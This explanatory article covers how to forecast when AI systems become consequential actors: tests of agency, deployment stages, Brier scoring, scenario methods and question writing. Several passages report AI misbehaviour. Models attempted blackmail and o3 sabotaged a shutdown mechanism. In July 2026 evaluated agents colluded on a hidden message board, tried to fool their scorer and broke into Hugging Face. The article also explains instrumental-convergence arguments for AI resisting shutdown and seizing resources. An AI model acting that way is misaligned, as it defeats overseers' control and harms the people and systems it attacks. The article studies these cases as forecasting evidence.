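# Forecasting when advanced AI systems will become consequential actors

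## What it means to forecast an AI system as an actor

A consequential actor is an AI system, or a group of them, whose own choices change economic, political or strategic outcomes enough that other actors must take them into account. Researchers, professional forecasters, AI companies and government analysts all give dates and probabilities for when advanced AI systems will become consequential actors. Their dates differ by decades, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they use the same name for different events.

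Most of the candidates are AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account.

### Four tests for an actor

A system can change economic outcomes without being an actor, as a spreadsheet does. Four tests separate an actor from a tool: whether the system chooses among options, whether it can carry out its choice, whether it holds resources or authority, and whether others adjust to it. None of these tests requires consciousness. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly uses "intention" broadly, to cover any impetus for action, human or artificial.

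A chatbot that only returns text is barely an actor. It makes a choice in a limited sense, by selecting one answer from a vast number of possible ones, but the person who reads the answer decides what to do about it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes chatbots, which produce content, from agents, which accomplish goals on someone's behalf. Whether a system is a chatbot or an agent depends heavily on the tools its users connect to it. ChatGPT, for example, can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a suitable tool (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). The same model can therefore change from a chatbot into an agent when a user connects new tools, and a forecaster who watches only the release of new models will miss the change.

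A trading program whose only rule is to sell a share when its price falls five percent below its average for the past month passes three of the four tests. It places its own orders and draws on the fund's account, and rival traders may study its habits and trade against them. It fails the test of choice because the person who wrote the rule did the choosing. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a criterion from the computer scientists Russell and Norvig that applies here: a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. One can predict what this program will do by reading the rule. A trading system that learned its strategy from data and revised it every week would be a harder case, and much closer to an actor.

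A coding agent in 2026 chooses and acts within limits that people set. When an engineer gives it a bug report, it chooses which files to read, what to change and when to rerun the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 flagship model, lists installing and testing software, filling out forms and updating customer records among the model's uses, though these are a vendor's claims about its own product. But such an agent mostly chooses how to pursue goals that people set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

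The coding agent is weakest on resources and authority. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), but this is money people spend on agents rather than money agents control. On authority, Plumb's *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let some changes to live software go through on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. Much of a one-month change in a trade publication's survey may come from who happened to answer, but it illustrates that authority can shrink while capability grows. Tata Consultancy Services, which sells such systems, asked more than 1,300 executives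 a stricter question and found that only 10 percent of their organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without human approval (Sostav, *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*).

People inside OpenAI clearly adjust to coding agents. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 30 percent of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The company's documented working time on safety and alignment also rose by 77 percent from January to September, and growth picked up after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The agents arguably passed all four tests during the break-in, using access nobody had meant to give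 them. Forecasters therefore have to consider that a system can take authority as well as receive it from people.

People can just as easily see actors where there are none. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents that drew wide attention in January 2026. Security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that people had largely directed. A million accounts that post, reply and organise look like a crowd of actors from outside, but applying the test of choice means finding out who was behind the posts.

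All four tests are matters of degree. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes rating AI systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced on several separate dimensions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade the complexity of an agent's goals on a scale. Anyone forecasting when AI will become an actor therefore has to specify how much choice and how much authority would count.

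### Capability, deployment and transformation

The report by Sarma and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, also separates three stages, and this distinction helps most in making sense of conflicting dates. Capability arrives when a system that can do the work first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment arrives when people build that capability into widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Language models drafted most of the report's prose, which the researchers directed and checked, so it is more useful as an overview of the field than as new evidence.

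Their example is a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. AGI here means roughly systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above, though there are many competing definitions. Both forecasts may be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the computer scientist is predicting when a capability will arrive and the economist is predicting when it will transform labour.

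On the length of the gaps between capability, deployment and transformation, Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They contrast this with the speed of software, citing ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the ChatGPT figure measures only adoption, while the electricity figure measures the time from first adoption to productivity gains. Fast uptake is therefore good evidence that the gap between capability and deployment can be short, but it is weak evidence about the gap between deployment and transformation. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment, which is possible, though no historical case can settle whether it would.

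The probability of each stage also limits the probability of the stages that depend on it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2030 some AI system will be able to run a large firm's purchasing, and a 40 percent chance that, if so, a large firm will have handed over the job by then. The chance that both happen is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent. Successful deployment can never be more likely by a given date than the capability it requires. People who treat a capability date as the date of an economic or political change leave out the probability of deployment.

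This matters for the four tests because researchers can show in a laboratory that a system chooses well and carries out its choices, but the system usually gains authority only after it is deployed, and others may adjust to it later still. Some systems, such as those with dangerous hacking skills, can matter before anyone deploys them. This is why Sarma and colleagues want safety and security measures to follow capability, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects.

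### Probabilities over dates, and how to score them

A careful forecaster spreads 100 percent of probability over the possible years and "never" rather than naming a single year. Adding up the probabilities from the present to a given date gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. For example, a forecaster might give 10 percent by the end of 2028, 30 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2035 and 75 percent by 2050, leaving 10 percent for later dates and 15 percent for never. The median is the date at which the total reaches 50 percent, here 2035.

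A second forecaster could also have a median of 2035 but give the event only a 2 percent chance by 2028. The difference between 10 percent and 2 percent should matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to prepare for 2028, and the medians don't show it.

Surveys still report medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments, and 2037 among the public.

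Some median forecasts assume that the event will happen, and readers often overlook that condition. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2047 as the median year if that happens. The chance of it happening by 2047 is therefore about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), which is approximate because the two figures are group medians of separate answers. The unconditional median year must be later than 2047.

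One can check a forecaster's probabilities once the outcomes are known. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70 percent of the events called 70 percent likely occur. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If half the events in a set happen, someone who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

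The Brier score also rewards telling the likely events from the unlikely ones. For each question take the stated probability $p$, subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and average over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Boris, on four questions.

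| Outcome | Ana's probability | Ana's squared gap | Boris's probability | Boris's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Happened | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Did not happen | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Did not happen | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.11 | | 0.21 |

Boris came closer on three of the four questions but still has the worse score, because squaring heavily penalizes a confident error. The scores depend heavily on the last row. If that event had happened, Boris would have scored about 0.006 and Ana about 0.16. Four questions are too few to show who is the better forecaster. That takes at least dozens, preferably ones that do not all depend on the same event.

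Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is 0.21. If the same person exaggerates to 100 percent, the expected penalty rises to 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $q$ expects a penalty of $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$.

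A distribution over dates can be scored by splitting it into yes-or-no questions, one for each date. If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, a forecaster who gave it a 10 percent chance by then receives a penalty of 0.01, and one who gave it 2 percent receives 0.0004. If it has happened, the penalties are 0.81 and about 0.96. Either way, the first few dates provide little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast whose median is 2035. Sarma and colleagues find strong calibration on forecasting platforms for well-specified, short-term questions, but warn that this does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. The field has no resolved AGI forecasts to score.

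### AI agents in late 2026

As of late November 2026, agents can finish long pieces of checkable work, do less well where the work calls for judgment, and hold little authority of their own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the time-horizon measurements made by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports secondhand that recent models manage tasks of about a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results from real work are weaker. OpenAI estimates that from March to October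 its agents' unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The company cautions that part of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the contrast as evidence that benchmark charts badly mislead about present ability and future growth. The contrast supports his claim about present ability in messy work, but a few months of one company's data are weak evidence for his claim about growth. Deployment is further behind. Only about 15 percent of 501 executives told the consultancy Deloitte that their companies use multiple agents in a coordinated way at scale, according to the Russian business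 magazine Инк. Miley (2026), in *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*, still writes of a "coming wave".

### The order of work

To estimate a probability from present conditions, a forecaster first infers which future actors those conditions make possible, then writes a question about one of them that an observer could settle. Before answering it, she checks how accurate long-range technology forecasts have been, so she can judge how wide her distribution should be. She then makes separate estimates from historical base rates, measured trends in capability, models of how AI speeds up its own development, evidence on economic adoption and on political and strategic roles, and the judgments of researchers, forecasters and markets. These estimates will usually disagree. She combines them into one distribution, writes down what would change her mind, and revises as the evidence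 comes in.

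## Inferring which future actors could exist from present conditions

It is safer to list the possible actors before estimating when any of them will appear, because a forecaster who starts by asking when AGI will arrive has already assumed that the actor will be a single, very general system. Each entry should describe the candidate and list which of the things it needs already exist and which are missing. For instance, an AI purchasing manager for a large firm needs a model that can negotiate with suppliers, a payment account, and directors who will let it sign contracts. The payment account is the easiest of these to obtain. The list can include unlikely candidates. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to look for scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate preparation, much as defence planners prepare for attacks they think improbable.

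There are four main ways to identify possible future actors: extrapolating from present systems, assuming one new technology and working out its social effects, asking what almost any goal-seeking system would pursue, and asking which actors would survive competition.

### Extending present systems

CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, starts from the systems of 2025 and varies whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. In one resulting scenario, a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. In another, professional hackers run uncensored copies of an agent that a company had released for anyone to use.

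Forecasters can also start from developers' plans. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites OpenAI's division of AI progress into five stages. The third stage is systems that act for a user over several days, and the fifth is systems that function as entire organisations. This is decent evidence of what the company will try to build, but little evidence of whether it will succeed.

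Projections from present conditions become outdated quickly. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, which opens in mid-2025, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but the tasks that agents could finish actually kept getting longer through 2026. CFG offered the plateau as one of five possibilities, so this isn't a failed prediction, but anyone who had planned around it would have been preparing for the wrong actors within two years.

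A more serious objection is that studying one system doesn't show what many will do together. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, as a cartel would, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Someone who examined only one pricing program would not have found this behavior.

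### Assuming one technology and applying social science

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumes one technology that doesn't yet exist, the brain emulation or "em", and applies standard economics and social science to it. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, with the same skills and mental habits as that person. Where the theory leaves a detail open, Hanson picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

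Hanson's argument about wages illustrates the method. An employer can train one em and copy it for the price of the hardware. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, employers have a reason to make more, and the extra workers push wages down. Hanson concludes that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once emulations of some 1,000 people, with about as many useful adjustments to their minds, compete for jobs. The copies of one person would form a "clan", whose members would trust each other more than identical twins do. Clans would then borrow money, bear legal liability and bargain politically as units, which makes them a kind of actor that forecasters would not have identified by extrapolating from the AI systems of 2016.

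The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, accepts Hanson's premise about the technology but rejects most of his conclusions. Hanson reasons that people usually behave a certain way in a given situation, so copies of people will too. But he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thinks they would choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, so ordinary human behaviour would tell us little about the copies. In another Econlib post, he argues that no standard theory predicts whom employers would copy, and that if they copy the most robot-like people, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details are wrong. Hanson's hundreds of details all depend on the same assumption, so an error in it would undermine them together.

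Caplan also disputes Hanson's claim that ordinary humans would live comfortably on their investments because ems would depend on the same legal and financial systems. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, so one human year spans many em generations. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and a year holds 100 generations, the chance of a seizure within the year is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but for any actor that runs much faster than people, a tiny risk per decision can add up to a large risk per calendar year.

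Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how fast factories could duplicate themselves and partly on how much growth sped up in the transitions from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, would slow growth. Caplan seems right that the estimate is weak, since two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from.

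The book also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Hanson has argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his scenario stays relevant even if ems earn only 10 percent of world income, and that ems would find plenty of work so long as no single team invents AGI. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he suggests that people who don't know which technologies will appear should define many scenarios and apply theory to each. They could then use betting markets to estimate how likely each technology is. A proposal Hanson wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy uses the same scenario method but assumes that human-level AI comes from the slow accumulation of ordinary software tools and that no one actor dominates.

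A clan of emulated minds depends on cheap emulation, so it can't be more likely than cheap emulation, though a vivid description of clan politics makes this easy to forget. Likewise, deployment can't be more likely than the capability it requires.

### Reasoning from goals that most agents would share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), tried to reason about advanced AI without knowing how engineers would build it. Whatever long-term goal a system pursues, it is less likely to succeed if someone switches it off or changes its goal, or if it runs out of money, energy or computing power. A capable system will therefore tend to avoid shutdown, protect its goal and gather resources, even if nobody asked it to. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It suggests that one possible future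 actor is a system that competes with people for resources and control, whatever its original purpose.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models can resist being shut down. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite tests in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, and Hadfield and Koh cite a report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Researchers designed the blackmail simulations to set a model's goals in conflict, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

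The main objection is that the argument applies only to systems with lasting goals. A system that answers one request and stops has little use for savings. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences at all, and they warn that developers can't be sure what their systems are optimising. However, developers are spending money to give systems lasting goals because customers want agents that persist. Hadfield and Koh quote an example of the instructions the industry has in mind, which is to make $1 million on a retail platform with a budget of $100,000. An agent that could do this over several months would fit the argument much better than a chatbot does. The argument still doesn't establish when such a system will exist or whether it would get what it seeks.

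### Reasoning from what competition selects

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, asks which AI systems will spread rather than what any one of them wants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) bases the argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's claim that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and multiply at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build varied systems, base new ones on old ones, and make more of those that sell. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He calls such agents "selfish" because of their effects, whatever their motives. The overview's examples of selfish behaviour include AI systems helping people build successors that are more intelligent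 but harder to understand, which reduces human control.

A forecaster can calculate how fast selection would spread a trait. Suppose 1 percent of deployed agents have a trait that makes customers order more copies, and these agents multiply 10 percent faster each quarter than the others. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each quarter, so they become equal in size after about 48 quarters, or 12 years. With a 50 percent advantage, this takes about 11 quarters, or just under three years. The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage, which nobody has measured for any trait on Hendrycks's list.

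Selection doesn't have to favour selfishness. Humans bred dogs from wolves, and Caplan expects employers to select ems so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat. Whether he is right depends largely on how well the people doing the selecting can tell what they are getting. Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers can't perfectly tell them apart from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The result is extreme because the model is so simple, but it shows why forecasters should watch how reliably customers and developers can detect a bad agent before they order more copies of it.

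### One dominant system or many services

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are easiest to picture with one powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued instead that general intelligence would belong to a large collection of AI services. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services, including better AI. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and AI could improve very quickly without any single system improving itself.

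Hanson also doubts that one system will dominate, because innovation in computer science has so far come in modest steps, and a lone team would need an enormous one to invent AGI. The usual reply to Drexler is that some buyers want an agent they can tell to earn money and then leave alone, rather than a service.

Recent work on economies of agents describes a possibility between a single system and a set of separate services. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify such economies by whether people designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by how freely they mix with the human economy. They think the present course leads to an unplanned economy that mixes very freely. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which agents needed energy to keep running and could produce resources, but received no economic instructions. The agents traded, supported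 one another temporarily and negotiated over access to opportunities. Markets can therefore appear without anyone programming them. Scarcity alone may not explain this, because language models learn from text written by people, which contains many descriptions of trade (Hadfield and Koh mention economics textbooks in particular).

The order in which AI's effects arrive also influences which actors appear. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares three paths. In the "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced agents in a world much like today's. In the "turbocharged economy", agents spread through many industries first, and societies learn to handle them by trial and error. In "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions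 and coordinate before it acts much on its own. On this last path, early AI is infrastructure, so the first actors to change may be human institutions, which AI could help to see their situation more clearly or, if things go badly, mislead.

Forethought tentatively expects the change in how people think and coordinate to come early. It argues that technologies rarely make large jumps, so systems weaker than AGI should be able to change a great deal, and that present systems look close to doing so. To compare two candidates, it suggests asking what each one requires technically, who is investing in it, how quickly people would adopt it, and whether one would probably need the other to exist first. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than about what the order is, which seems fair because slow adoption could still leave the weaker systems with little effect before stronger ones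 arrive. Forethought replies that adoption can be sudden once quality is good enough, but it bases this on a few examples, such as smartphones and navigation apps.

### What counts as one actor

Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that tries to improve an internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap agents, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. It isn't clear whether this story contains one AI actor, 18 or dozens. This is partly because, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains, one can identify an AI system by its trained model, by an agent's configuration (the model plus its instructions and tools) or by one running instance. The same configuration may run as thousands of instances at once.

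A forecast that "AI actors" will control a tenth of some market by 2035 therefore means little until it names a unit.

| Unit | What it includes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Every system that runs on the same trained model | Copies with different instructions may work against each other |
| One running copy | A single run, often on a single task | Thousands of copies may pursue one goal |
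| A group of copies | All the copies that coordinate, even across different models | Members come and go within hours |
| A company run largely by AI | The firm, its assets and the agents that manage it | Human owners may still make the decisions that matter |
| A laboratory with its AI | Staff, models and computers together | It hides conflict between the staff and the AI |

Arbel and colleagues propose using shared goals to decide what counts as one agent, and illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't change Betty's behaviour, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each twin is satisfied whenever either gets her way, punishing only one is useless, so the law must treat them as one. A forecaster can similarly ask whether the other copies of an AI system would carry on one copy's work if someone shut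 that copy down.

The same authors propose a legal form for AI systems, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. They argue that its AI managers would share control only with systems that share their goals, because any other system might spend the assets on its own projects. On this argument, badly organised companies would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single agents. This is the selection argument again, with legal liability added to make obeying the law profitable. It has a similar weakness, since human companies survive for decades with considerable internal conflict. Delaware, where many American companies register, still requires directors to be natural persons, so for now a company run by AI there needs a human board.

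### An actor nobody had planned

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to identify the unit that acted, even afterwards. The company's first account, reported in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), described a single "autonomous AI agent system". About five weeks later, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

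OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, which gave them a common interest in fooling the automated scorer. One agent set up the board on 8 July, and within a week the participants had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack began on 11 July and seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

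None of the more obvious units fits as the actor. The group included copies of at least two models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5 percent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, so the actor was not "the model" either. It was also not any single copy, since the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One agent had considerable influence over the others but was well short of controlling them. It did a lot of organising and sent about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it.

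The counts are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, lacked some of the agents' communication, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But they had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and even with a moderate error in the totals, the group would still consist of more than one agent.

Probably none of the four methods would have put this group on a list in advance. Someone extrapolating from the record of individual agents would have predicted longer tasks and better hacking. Instrumental convergence does better, because the agents sought information and access that would help with almost any version of their task. But it predicts that a lone agent would try to survive, and some of these agents ended their own runs early so that others could learn from the result. Drexler's picture of separate products,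 each doing its own job, describes what OpenAI intended rather than what happened. Still, the conditions were visible beforehand: many copies running at once, a common goal and some shared infrastructure. A forecaster could look for other places where those three conditions coincide, such as a large company that runs thousands of agents on the same internal systems.

### How well people have named future actors

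In 2004, the US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for American policymakers, published *Mapping the Global Future*, a report in its *Global Trends* series that looked ahead to 2020. The report predicted that China and India would emerge as major powers, which has held up well for China and reasonably well for India. It also predicted that similar Islamist groups would supersede al-Qaeda. One of its four fictional scenarios described a new caliphate, and Islamic State proclaimed one in 2014.

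That record is good evidence that forecasters can anticipate kinds of actor, but much weaker evidence that they can name particular ones. China and India were already large states, so the council only had to judge their growth. The armed group that became Islamic State already existed in Iraq in 2004, but picking it out from dozens of others would have been much harder. The council also expected global companies to become more numerous and more Asian. Facebook was then ten months old and OpenAI would not be founded for another eleven years, so nobody could have identified either by extrapolating from the leading firms of 2004. The caliphate scenario also looks better in hindsight, because readers remember the one that resembles later events and forget the other three. A fair test would score the forecasts for every actor in every edition, including actors that never became important.

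Writers on AI did worse at predicting what kind of machine would be built. Hanson expected emulations to come first and other AI to lag far behind. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, notes, looking back over 25 years, that machine learning led to digital intelligence while measuring brains did not. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned mostly about agents with definite goals. Language models first learn to predict the next word, and whatever goals they have come from several later layers of training and instruction that nobody fully understands. Drexler, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, says that language models diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract account of how AI development would be organised still fits quite well. He is judging his own work, so the second claim deserves some caution.

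Even enthusiasts who understand a technology can fail to foresee the actors it will create. Forethought quotes an optimistic 1991 paper on hypertext, the linked text on which the web runs. The paper argued that hypertext could be valuable with only a small community of users, and that it would be hard for it to reach as many readers as serious books do. Someone who believed this would not have predicted that a search company would be among the most powerful firms of 2020.

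These cases suggest describing candidate actors by their role and resources, without specifying the technology behind them. The description "a group of AI systems that controls more than $1 billion and that no person directs day to day" could still apply if the technology changed, but "a brain emulation clan" could not. The cases also suggest reserving some probability for actors missing from the list. There is no good way to calculate how much, but after July 2026 a forecaster who reserves none is overconfident.

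## Writing a question that can be settled

"A group of AI systems that controls more than $1 billion and that no person directs day to day" is good enough for a list of candidates, but two careful observers could disagree about whether such a group exists. Suppose the managers of an investment fund read a weekly summary of what its AI has bought. One observer would say that nobody directs the fund day to day, and the other would say that the managers do. Forecasters prevent such disputes by writing resolution criteria, which specify what observation will settle the question and who decides.

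Even questions about simple events need a rule for how they will be settled. The rapper Cardi B appeared in the halftime show at the 2026 Super Bowl, and traders on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket argued about whether she had performed. At least one trader complained to the American futures regulator (Cohen, 2026). A rule's details can also change a forecast more than any fact about AI. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten put the chance of an "AI created song" reaching the charts at anywhere from 5 to 80 percent, depending on what counted as one.

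### The choices a question writer makes

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* condenses 125 forecasts from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold into headlines. One of them, which stood at 83 percent in June 2026, is that AI replaces most call-centre workers. "Replaces" could mean that AI can answer the calls or that companies have let the staff go, so anyone turning this headline into a question would first have to choose between capability and deployment.

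"Most" then needs a threshold, such as half the number of people who worked in American call centres in 2025. The writer must then decide whether the cause matters. Employment would also fall if companies moved the work abroad, and nobody can measure exactly how much of a fall is due to AI. It is often better to ask only about the number of workers and leave the cause to a separate question.

The data should come from someone with no stake in the answer. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* depended on whether OpenAI would rate one of its own systems as at least a "Medium" risk for autonomy by the end of 2025. It resolved Yes without trouble, but OpenAI controlled the outcome. Developers also revise their figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had changed several scores after publishing its launch page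 for GPT-6 Astra. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model's score on a test of how often it makes things up went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent in one afternoon, then back again. The answer to a question with a threshold of 3 percent would have depended on when someone checked the score.

A question needs two deadlines, one for the event and a later one for the evidence, because official statistics appear months after the period they cover. It also needs a named judge for unclear cases.

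The writer has to plan for the data series ending or changing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index with harder tasks soon after Astra's launch. If a question had asked about the first model to score 70, that score would suddenly have become harder to reach. It helps to name the version of the index and a substitute to use if that version is discontinued. Cancelling the question is simpler but can bias the record of resolved questions. If AI changed office work so much that a statistics agency abandoned its old job categories, cancelling the questions that relied on them would remove the cases in which the answer was most likely Yes.

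### What definitions do to dates

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about two milestones that sound alike. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

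This gap of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey defined it only by what machines could do. It seems more likely that respondents pictured different things when they read the two phrases. Their answers were also unstable. In one year, the median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116, a change of 48 years, while the median for HLMI moved by 13 years.

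Specialists can also use definitions inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as systems that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard. They also report that participants in 2024 policy exercises gave very different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI, so a loose definition can mislead both forecasters and the people who act on their forecasts.

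AI Digest's headlines may hide a similar problem. The list gives a 17 percent chance of a "major breakthrough" in continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after its release) by December 2026, and a 78 percent chance by a later December. It is at least as likely that two question writers meant different things by "major breakthrough" as that forecasters expected remarkable progress between the two dates.

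### Four milestones and what they would miss

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is one of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus. Between the end of October 2025 and late July 2026, its median forecast moved from October 2027 to August 2028, while the median for a companion question about the "first general AI system" moved from June 2033 to October 2032.

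The early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
- a score of at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous word refers to
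- a mathematics score at the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, an American school exam, from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system also had to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example. This requirement ruled out simply combining four specialised programs.

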